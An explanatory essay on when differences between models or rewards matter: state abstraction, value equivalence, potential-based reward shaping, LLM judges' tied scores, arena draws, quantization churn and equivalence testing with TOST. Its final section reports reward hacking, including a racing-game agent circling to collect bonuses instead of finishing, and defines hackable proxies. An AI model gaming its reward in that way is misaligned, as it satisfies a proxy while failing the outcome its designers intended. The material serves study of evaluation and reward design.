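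The loosest rule, which ignores any difference that doesn't affect the best action, can fail even for an agent that only needs to know what to do. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example, slightly simplified here. An agent chooses twice between a solid and a dashed arrow. The first solid arrow gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state called Rich, where both arrows give 3. The first dashed arrow gives 1 and leads to a state called Poor, where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. Starting with solid gives a total of $0 + 3 = 3$, while starting with dashed gives at most $1 + 1 = 2$.

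Dashed is an optimal action in both Rich and Poor, so the loosest rule merges them. The merged state has a single estimated value $v$, so the agent rates the first solid arrow at $0 + v$ and the first dashed arrow at $1 + v$. It prefers dashed whatever $v$ is, and gets a total reward of 2 instead of 3. The agent can act optimally in either state without telling them apart, but it has to tell them apart to learn which one to go to. The rule that also requires equal values would keep them separate, because Rich is worth 3 and Poor is worth 1.

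Walsh and colleagues compare the rules in a grid world where each state records two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour never helps the agent, but the penalty for changing it depends on the current colour. A rule that preserves the value of every action under optimal play must therefore keep the colour, but a rule that preserves only an optimal action and its value can drop it. Both rules can drop the counter. If the colour and counter each have $d$ possible values, the number of states grows with $d^2$ without merging, grows with $d$ if we drop only the counter, and doesn't depend on $d$ if we drop both. The loosest rule also drops one of the coordinates, and planning then gives a suboptimal policy.

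Jong and Stone found a way to use the loosest rule more safely. In their simulated taxi task, the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. They let the agent ignore the destination only while it carries out an extended action, called an option. The agent still uses the full state to decide whether to start the option, so it learns to avoid options that lower its reward.

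Often, few states can be merged exactly. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact merging saves nothing where no two states are exactly alike, and studies merging states that are nearly alike. The agent may then lose some reward, and theorems about approximate merging limit how much. But a limit on the loss from planning doesn't automatically cover learning. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that the usual guarantees for agents that learn a model of their environment do not simply carry over when the agent observes only merged states.

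### Models that give the same plans

A model of an environment predicts the reward and the next state after each action. Two models can make different predictions and still be equally good for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when this happens. Planning algorithms repeatedly update a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state. For a policy $\pi$ and discount factor $\gamma$, one update is

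$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right],$$

the expected reward in state $s$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, while a simplified model predicts the same reward but says the action always leads to C. If $v$ is 0 at A, 10 at B and 5 at C, the expected next value is 5 in both cases, so the model and the true dynamics are equivalent with respect to $v$. They are no longer equivalent if we also include a function that is 1 at A and B but 0 at C, because its expected next value is 1 under the true dynamics and 0 under the model. Adding $2v$ instead would have made no difference, because models that agree on some functions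 also agree on all their linear combinations.

The class of equivalent models can only shrink as we add policies and functions, and Grimm and colleagues calculated by how much. With 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the possible transition probabilities form a space of 360 dimensions. Requiring agreement on four policies (one that always takes each action) and five linearly independent functions leaves at most 200 dimensions. With ten such functions, only the true model is left.

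Planning applies the update many times, so two models must agree on more than the starting function. The proof that they lead to the same solution requires them to agree on a set of functions that the updates never leave. This requirement plays the role of congruence, and it is hard to meet in practice because we rarely know in advance which functions the planner will produce. Still, in experiments on three standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, training limited models for value equivalence generally led to better agent performance than training them to predict the next state. But a new goal can bring new value functions, so two models that gave the same plans for the old goal may give different plans for the new one.

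### Potential shaping

Developers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn, and they don't want the additions to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this is safe if the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is potential shaping.

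Let $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent at Start can quit for a reward of 6 or move to Middle for no reward. At Middle, it can move to Goal for a reward of 10 or return to Start for no reward. The potential is 2 at Start, 5 at Middle and 0 at both endings. This adds $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ to the reward for moving from Start to Middle, $0.9 \times 2 - 5 = -3.2$ for going back, $-5$ for reaching Goal and $-2$ for quitting. For comparison, the last column shows a plain bonus of 2.5 for each arrival at Middle, with no deductions.

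| Route from Start | Original return | With potential shaping | With a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Middle, then Goal | 9 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Middle, Start, Middle, then Goal | 7.29 | 5.29 | 11.8 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | −2 | 13.2 |

Potential shaping lowers every return by 2, the potential of Start, so it leaves the order of the routes unchanged. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and with discounting the two amounts cancel. With the plain bonus, the agent does best by never finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this kind of delay under rewards that language models write. Those rewards don't have the potential form, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

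*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a cycle can earn a nonzero shaping reward, although people sometimes say it earns none. In the example, going from Start to Middle and back earns $2.5 - 0.9 \times 3.2 = -0.38$. The proof shows that the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same constant for every policy, so no policy gains an advantage by looping.

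*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. If the quitting state had a potential of 5, quitting would return $6 + 4.5 - 2 = 8.5$, more than the 7 for going to Goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we assume more about the environment, any change to the rewards other than potential shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best.

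The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the optimal policies stay the same. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the largest distance. At half the largest distance, the potential is −0.5, so a step into lava raises it to 0 and earns 0.5 in shaping reward, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only the task's own reward favours reaching it. An agent that hasn't yet learned this may be drawn to the lava.

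Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* also helps explain why the harm is temporary. It proves that an agent with potential shaping makes the same learning updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which takes time to correct if it is bad.

Researchers now also use potential shaping to train language models. *TACO* (2026) gives models that use tools an extra training signal in the form of a difference in potential. But the signal enters training through GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of answers, and the potential only approximates the value of a state. *TACO* therefore calls the theorem a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee.

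### Ambiguity and tolerance

Algorithms often have to infer a reward function from demonstrations or from people's preferences. Many reward functions may fit equally well however much data there is, in which case the reward is only partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition under which this ambiguity is harmless. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be what someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when the substitution condition holds with $f$ as the metric and $g$ as the use, so that reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result.

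If the reward is used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, any change to it is harmless as long as each state keeps the same set of optimal actions. Demonstrations by an optimal agent that sometimes takes each of its optimal actions provide enough information for this purpose, and so do records of the total reward each episode earned. In practice, though, training may not find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may then be wise to preserve the order of all policies, which potential shaping does but some other changes that keep the same optimal actions do not.

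Even perfectly reliable comparisons between outcomes may not be enough to determine which action is best. Suppose one reward function gives three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 10, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. A person who always prefers the better outcome ranks them the same way under both. But a gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes is worth 5, which is more than the middle outcome under the first function and less under the second, so the ranking doesn't determine whether to take the gamble or the middle outcome.

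How often people make mistakes can supply the missing information. In a common model of human choice, people choose the better of two outcomes with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value. They would choose the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time under the first function and 99.99% of the time under the second, so enough repeated comparisons would reveal which is right. This depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes. No simple model fully captures human behaviour, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far the assumption can be wrong before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

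The guarantee can fail when the environment changes, even if the data were perfect. Suppose that in training, crossing a bridge leads to A or B with equal probability, while staying put gives a reward of 6. The true reward is 4 at either place, but the learned reward is 10 at A and −2 at B. Crossing is worth 4 on average under both rewards, so each action has the same value under both, and staying is best. In the real environment, crossing leads to A nine times out of ten. Its true value is still 4, but its value under the learned reward is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 2 = 8.8$, so the agent wrongly crosses.

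Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If the data depend on the reward only through action values, the learned reward can imply any expected rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed. Demonstrations by an optimal agent are data of this kind, so more of them from the same simulator would not help. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because its formula contains no transition probabilities, and it preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and colleagues also assume that rewards can depend on where an action leads. Asking people to compare arrival at A with arrival at B would expose the error in the example, because the two are equally good under the true reward but 12 points apart under the learned one.

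## Does a tied score show that there is no real difference?

Evaluators rarely have a proof of equivalence like the ones for program fragments or shaped rewards. When two language models get equal or nearly equal scores, evaluators usually have only those scores to judge whether the models are equally good. They may be, but the scale may also be too coarse to separate them, the questions may be so easy that both models get them right, the differences may cancel in the average, or there may be too few questions to reveal a difference. Evaluators can check for each of these problems.

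### Judges that rate almost everything highly

Girrbach and colleagues found that AI judges often give the same response different ratings, and that the ratings bunch near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, two of the most consistent judges gave an average between 7 and 8 even to the responses that GPT-4 had rejected.

The researchers took 5,000 prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one GPT-4 preferred, and had the judges rate every response separately. They then counted agreement in two ways. On the lenient count, a judge agrees with GPT-4 if it rates the preferred response at least as high as the other one. On the strict count, it has to rate it higher. When ties stop counting as agreement, Llama 70B falls from 92.6% to 50.1% on a scale of 1 to 5, and InternLM2.5 20B falls from 85.9% to 16.9%. The two counts together also give the share of ties and of outright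 disagreement:

| Judge and scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale produced fewer ties for both judges. Llama's agreement rose by 11.1 points and its disagreement by only 4.3, so many of its ties on the short scale concealed a difference that it could detect. InternLM's agreement rose by 17.4 points and its disagreement by 17.8, about what we would get by tossing a coin for each broken tie. Adding steps to the scale helps a judge that can detect a difference but has no way to report it, but not one that can't tell the responses apart.

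Judges also don't use all the scores available to them. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses using several scoring formats. A scale of 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as a scale of 1 to 5, because the judges kept returning to the same few numbers. With a yes-or-no verdict, responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, so a program that keeps the best response to each prompt would mostly be choosing at random. The yes-or-no format came last when measured by how often the judge picked the right response as best, but it came first on Kendall's $\tau_b$, a standard measure of agreement, because $\tau_b$ discounts ties.

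### Why a good judge can make bad choices

In best-of-$n$ selection, a developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Developers often check the judge beforehand by correlating its scores with trusted reference scores over a large set of answers. But a judge can do well on this check merely by giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts.

Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives both answers to the easy prompt 85 and both answers to the hard prompt 25. The judge's scores have a 0.99 correlation with the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing between the two answers to either prompt because those answers are tied.

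Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this. GPT-5 judged four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Subtracting each prompt's average reduced the correlation to 0.27. GPT-5's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

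Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it had to choose between. The reference scores tied on only 16% of pairs, so most of the judge's ties were between answers that really differed.

Landesberg tested whether the judge could do better by showing it 7,000 pairs of answers side by side and asking which was better, with ties allowed. In 3,662 pairs, the judge had given both answers the same score when rating them separately, although their reference scores differed. It now chose one answer in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, rising to 94.1% where the difference in quality was large. It captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. The set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which inflate these figures, and the gains were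 less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates. But the result for the tied pairs is hard to explain unless the judge could already tell many of those answers apart.

### Full marks

A benchmark that is too easy produces a different kind of tie. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models can't be statistically distinguished and their scores approach the highest level observed. If the top models can't be distinguished but their scores are still far from that level, the paper calls this stagnation.

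The mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU are now close to saturation, so they are much less able to distinguish the best models. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models score above 90 on MMLU, and the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score on either benchmark. Developers may also omit a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, such as cost or a poor result.

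Two pupils who get full marks on a test of reducing fractions may be years apart in mathematics. Their scores are still good evidence that both can reduce fractions, which is enough if that is the only skill needed. But the scores are almost no evidence of how the pupils compare on harder problems, because the test cannot measure ability above its own level.

### Draws in the arena

Evaluation sites like Chatbot Arena turn people's votes into ratings, often by methods designed for chess. In the Elo system, a model with rating $r_a$ that meets one with rating $r_b$ has an expected score of

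$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_b - r_a)/400}},$$

and its rating then changes by $K(y - E_a)$, where $y$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. A model rated 1200 that meets one rated 1000 has an expected score of 0.76. If they draw and $K$ is 20, the stronger model loses about 5 points and the weaker one gains 5. The system thus treats every draw as evidence that the two are closer in ability than their ratings suggest.

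This makes sense in chess, where the players compete directly, but two chatbots asked for the capital of France are not competing directly. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that draws are better evidence about the question than about the models. They used three public datasets from the arena: LMArena (106,000 contests among 55 text models), SearchArena (24,000 among 13 models that search the web) and VisionArena (30,000 among 17 models that also take images). Between 30% and 40% of the contests were draws.

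They went through each dataset in order of time, predicting every outcome from the current ratings before updating them. Then they did it again without updating the ratings after draws, though they still predicted the draws. Skipping these updates, a third of the total, raised the number of correct predictions by an average of 3.0% under Elo and by between 0.5% and 1.1% under three other rating systems. If draws were good evidence of equal ability, skipping them should have made the predictions worse. The largest gain was for Elo on VisionArena, from 42.8% to 45.1% of contests. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so the improvement did not come from having fewer updates.

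Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 LMArena contests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Almost any model can answer a very easy question, and highly objective questions often have a single right answer that both models give. The gap between the two models' own ratings hardly mattered. Even among the most unequal tenth of pairs, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual.

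The labels are one model's judgments, and the gains in prediction are small, so this doesn't show that draws carry no information. A weak model that keeps drawing with a strong one on hard questions is probably better than people thought. But a rating system that ignores the question can't distinguish those draws from draws on easy questions, such as naming the capital of France.

### How differences cancel

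Averages can tie even when the scale is fine enough and the questions are hard enough. The clearest evidence comes from compressed models. Developers make a language model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. They usually justify this by showing that accuracy on some benchmark has barely changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips. The share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong is also known as churn.

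Let $b$ be the share of questions that the original gets right and the compressed model gets wrong, and let $h$ be the share where it is the other way round. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = h - b, \qquad \text{churn} = h + b.$$

Equal accuracy means that $h = b$, but both can be large. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of these shares to prove that accuracy alone cannot guarantee agreement on individual questions. If both models have accuracy $a$, churn can range from 0 to twice the smaller of $a$ and $1 - a$. Two models at 74% can differ on up to 52% of questions, while two models at 98% can differ on at most 4%. A near-perfect score therefore limits churn, but only on the questions in the test.

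It is surprising that the gains and losses are nearly equal, because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer can still become one of two other wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's confidence. When Llama2-70b answered MMLU questions correctly, it gave its first choice on average 0.76 more probability than its second, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances change close decisions more often, so a 4-bit version of the model changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones.

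Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong. If compression changes 5% of the right answers, the model loses 30 correct answers. If compression also changes 15% of the wrong answers, and half of those happen to become correct, the model gains 30 and its score is still 600.

The same mechanism affects reward models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization as random noise added to the margin by which a reward model prefers one response to another. If the margin is $z$ times the typical size of the noise, the preference flips with probability $\Phi(-z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% for a margin of zero, 16% for $z = 1$ and 2% for $z = 2$. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips came from comparisons with $z$ below 2. One compressed model reversed 2.68% of its preferences, but its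 accuracy fell by only 0.34 points, which was not statistically significant.

A compressed copy can even improve its score while changing many answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The original scored 49.6%. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5% and changed 5.0% of the answers. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8%, the highest of the three, but gave a different answer from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions. (These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are higher than the churn.)

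### An audit of compressed models

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) is the largest study of such ties. It collected public records of individual answers for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The study paired answers only if both models had received exactly the same prompt. The median churn was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

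In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of these, the two models still got different questions right. Half of the 145 ties had churn above 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others. As Singh says, exact ties are more likely to happen by chance on a short test, and this case came from an older and noisier generation of compressed models.

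Newer methods disturb models less. Median churn was 13.7% in the 1,398 comparisons from an archive of community-made models and 4.8% in 309 comparisons from a software vendor's more recent releases. But the changes in accuracy shrank by the same factor, so churn was about five times as large as the change in accuracy in both groups.

Random sampling causes some churn even without compression. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the same unmodified model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, with random sampling. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 of them. A churn of 20% on those problems would therefore be no evidence that compression had any effect. Before attributing churn to a replacement, an evaluator who samples answers should measure how much churn the original shows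 between its own runs. Sampling doesn't explain Khan and T's results, because they always took the option with the highest probability.

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, using rules fixed in advance. The audit covered method papers, model cards (the documentation published with a model) and vendors' documents. Of 17 claims, 16 met the audit's criteria. None of the 16 had a threshold, set beforehand, for how large a difference would count as negligible. None came with the individual answers for the tasks it was about, though three came with answers for other tasks. Five had too little information for a numerical assessment. By Singh's estimate, ten of the other eleven were based on enough questions to support equivalence within 2 percentage points, and one was borderline.

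So the audit shows that outsiders can't check the claims, because "negligible" has no definite meaning without a number and nobody can compute churn from two averages. It doesn't show that the claims were false, or even that most of the evaluations were too small.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer tests a model and a cheaper replacement on the same 100 questions. The replacement misses 10 questions that the original got right and gets 5 right that the original missed, so it scores 5 points lower. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, uses only the 15 questions on which the models differ. If each model were equally likely to be the one that got each of these right, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur 30% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, so a careless developer would report that the models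 perform equally well.

But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 1. The data fit a serious decline about as well as they fit no change. With fewer questions, the interval would be wider and a significant result even less likely, so anyone who takes "not significant" to mean "equivalent" can get a finding of equivalence by running a small test.

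This mistake is older than language models. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant. In Singh's collection, about 69% of the comparisons of community-made models and 78% of those from the vendor were inconclusive, because the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on data selected with the different scoring formats and correctly reported that they could detect no ordering among the formats, which is a weaker claim than saying the formats work equally well.

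### Two one-sided tests

No finite amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero. Data can show, however, that a difference is too small to matter, once someone has decided how small that is. The standard procedure, widely used in comparing drugs, is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. For two models it goes like this:

1. Before seeing any results, declare an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
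2. Run both models on the same questions, and compute the average difference $d$ and its standard error $SE$.
3. Test the hypothesis that the new model is worse by $m$ or more. Separately, test the hypothesis that it is better by $m$ or more. Use a 5% significance level for each.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent within $m$ only if the data reject both hypotheses.

In practice, one can simply check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. For large samples this means

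$$d - 1.645\,SE > -m \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,SE < m.$$

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, one for each test. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still 5%, since the new model can't be both worse by $m$ and better by $m$.

In this procedure we assume that there is a difference that matters until the data rule it out, whereas in an ordinary significance test we assume that there is no difference until the data show one. A small test therefore makes it harder to claim equivalence. With a margin of 2 points, we cannot claim that the replacement in the example is equivalent, because its interval runs from −11 to 1.

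Kaplan applied TOST to the quality of whole responses. An AI judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and the equivalence margin was fixed in advance at 0.3 points. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B passed, but a 3-bit version did not. The 3-bit version's loss ranged from 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems to 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so a tester who used only word problems might have found almost nothing wrong.

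A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. As a control, Kaplan included a way of speeding up a model that should not affect quality, because it leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged apart from rounding. On one of the two models tested, the control scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The difference is significant by an ordinary test because the interval excludes zero, but the whole interval lies within 0.3 of zero. Someone who cares only about differences of 0.3 or more can accept the control as equivalent and still look for a bug.

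### How many questions does it take?

The number depends on churn. On each question, the difference between two models is 1 if only the new one is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. If the average difference is zero, the variance of these values is exactly the churn $p_d$. Singh therefore estimates the number of questions as

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

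where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1 - \beta$ is the power, the chance of passing if the models really are equally accurate. With a level of 5% and a power of 80%, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842.

One of Singh's experiments compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a model to 4 bits. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Most readers would call that a tie. But going from the GPTQ version to the AWQ version lost 9.12% of the answers and gained 8.54%, which makes the churn 17.66%. With a margin of 2 points,

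$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}730.$$

The experiment had 1,000 problems. At this churn, running each version once on that many problems gives a 90% interval that extends about 2.2 points either side of the observed difference, which is too wide to fit inside a margin of 2 points even if the scores are identical. With fewer than about 1,200 problems, no result could have passed the test.

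The figure of 2,730 is too low because the formula allows for the interval crossing only one end of the margin, and when the true difference is zero it may cross either end. Lakens and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, both replace $\beta$ with $\beta/2$ in this case, which raises the second $z$ value from 0.842 to 1.282. About 3,780 problems are then needed, and 2,730 give a power of only 60%. The correction adds 39% to all of Singh's figures. The ten published claims that had enough questions still have enough, since Singh calculates that each of those evaluations could detect differences of half the margin or less.

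This assumes that the models are equally accurate. If they differ by 1 point, the interval has only 1 point to spare on one side, and the number of problems required rises to about 10,900. If they differ by 2 points or more, they should not pass, and no number of problems will make them pass reliably.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. By Singh's formula, testing a typical compressed model takes 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because the churn on GPQA is about a third as high. Testing both models on the same questions also greatly reduces the number needed. Across all the comparisons, that number is typically 1,855, but it would be 7,722 if the analysis treated the two sets of results as unrelated. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

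Adding more questions does not remove every source of error. Both GPTQ and AWQ use a sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh repeated the comparison with five such samples on four models and two benchmarks, and in five of the eight cases the choice of sample changed which method did better. Scoring can matter even more. In another test, changing the rule for extracting a model's final answer raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

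### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine what difference is too small to matter. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no theoretical or practical basis for setting this margin use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This is a reasonable way to report a study's precision, but a poor basis for deciding whether to replace something, because a hospital with a small testing budget can't tolerate more mistakes than one with a large budget. The margin should come from the intended use, based on how much worse the result could get before someone would regret the swap.

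The margin also has to be set before the results are known. An earlier version of Singh's audit treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's own margin. By that standard, five claims had too few questions, compared with one under the uniform margin of 2 points. Singh withdrew the analysis because an observed difference is an outcome, and none of the sources had set it as a limit. Developers are more tempted by the opposite mistake, which is to see a loss of 1.8 points and then decide that anything below 2 is negligible.

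### When the average is enough

One might reply that churn doesn't matter if the replacement gets as many answers right as before. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough when the model's actual task closely matches the benchmark. Landesberg similarly accepts overall measures for comparing models across many prompts, but not for choosing between answers to one prompt.

The reply is correct when the outcome of using a model depends only on its average score, because the substitution condition then holds. Suppose a company uses a model to send a million letters a year to the right department, and every misdirected letter wastes two minutes of someone's time. If the letters in the test are a representative sample, the expected amount of wasted time depends only on accuracy. Two models with 95% accuracy would each waste about 100,000 minutes a year, whichever letters they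 misdirect. If the company knows only that the models' accuracies are within 1 point of each other, the expected difference is at most 20,000 minutes a year, which it can weigh against the savings from the cheaper model.

The average may no longer be enough if any part of this story changes. If some letters report gas leaks and others a change of address, it matters which ones are missorted, just as it mattered which patients' side effects the annotators missed in Yang and Wang's simulated drug study. If the staff can correct a hundred letters a day but not a thousand, the timing of errors matters too. And if the company starts using the model to write replies, accuracy at sorting letters is little guide to their quality. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in conversation, as judged by GPT-4, even though their benchmark accuracy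 had held up. This does not always happen, as Kaplan's 4-bit model shows, but establishing that took a separate test of whole responses.

Churn also matters to people who have already adapted to the old model. Suppose a user has collected 50 mathematics problems that the GPTQ version solves, and that these are typical of the ones it gets right. The AWQ version will fail to solve about six of them. It will solve about a third of the problems that the user had given up on, but the user may never try those again.

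## What happens when training optimises a reward that cannot tell behaviours apart?

Someone who replaces one finished model with another can test both, but training produces a behaviour that didn't exist before. It adjusts a model step by step to raise its reward. When two behaviours earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one the finished model will show.

Training usually optimises a proxy reward in place of the true reward, which is what the designers want. For example, a final-answer checker is a proxy for sound mathematics. Because a proxy ignores some differences between behaviours, raising it might lower the true reward. Even if that never happens, training has to end with some mixture of the behaviours that score the same under the proxy.

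### When more proxy reward means less true reward

In one racing game, a boat controlled by a learning algorithm went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track. Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is possible at all. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the total rewards that a policy $\pi$ can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

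$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

An unhackable proxy may give the same reward to policies with different true rewards, because ties don't count as reversals. The proxy is a simplification of the true reward if the two rankings differ only in such ties. A simplification never reverses the order of two policies or separates two with equal true rewards, so the true reward refines it. The substitution condition instead requires the proxy to refine the true reward, so a tie on a simplification doesn't show that two policies are equally good.

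Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy gives one point per room cleaned. In the table, the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom, and either 2 or 3 for the kitchen.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True reward, kitchen worth 2 | True reward, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
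| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The proxy becomes hackable when the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom. If the kitchen is worth 3, for example, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy ranks it lower. If the kitchen is worth 2, cleaning more rooms is always better, so the proxy is unhackable.

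Leaving rooms out of the proxy can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the true reward for cleaning each of the three rooms is 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two has twice the true reward.

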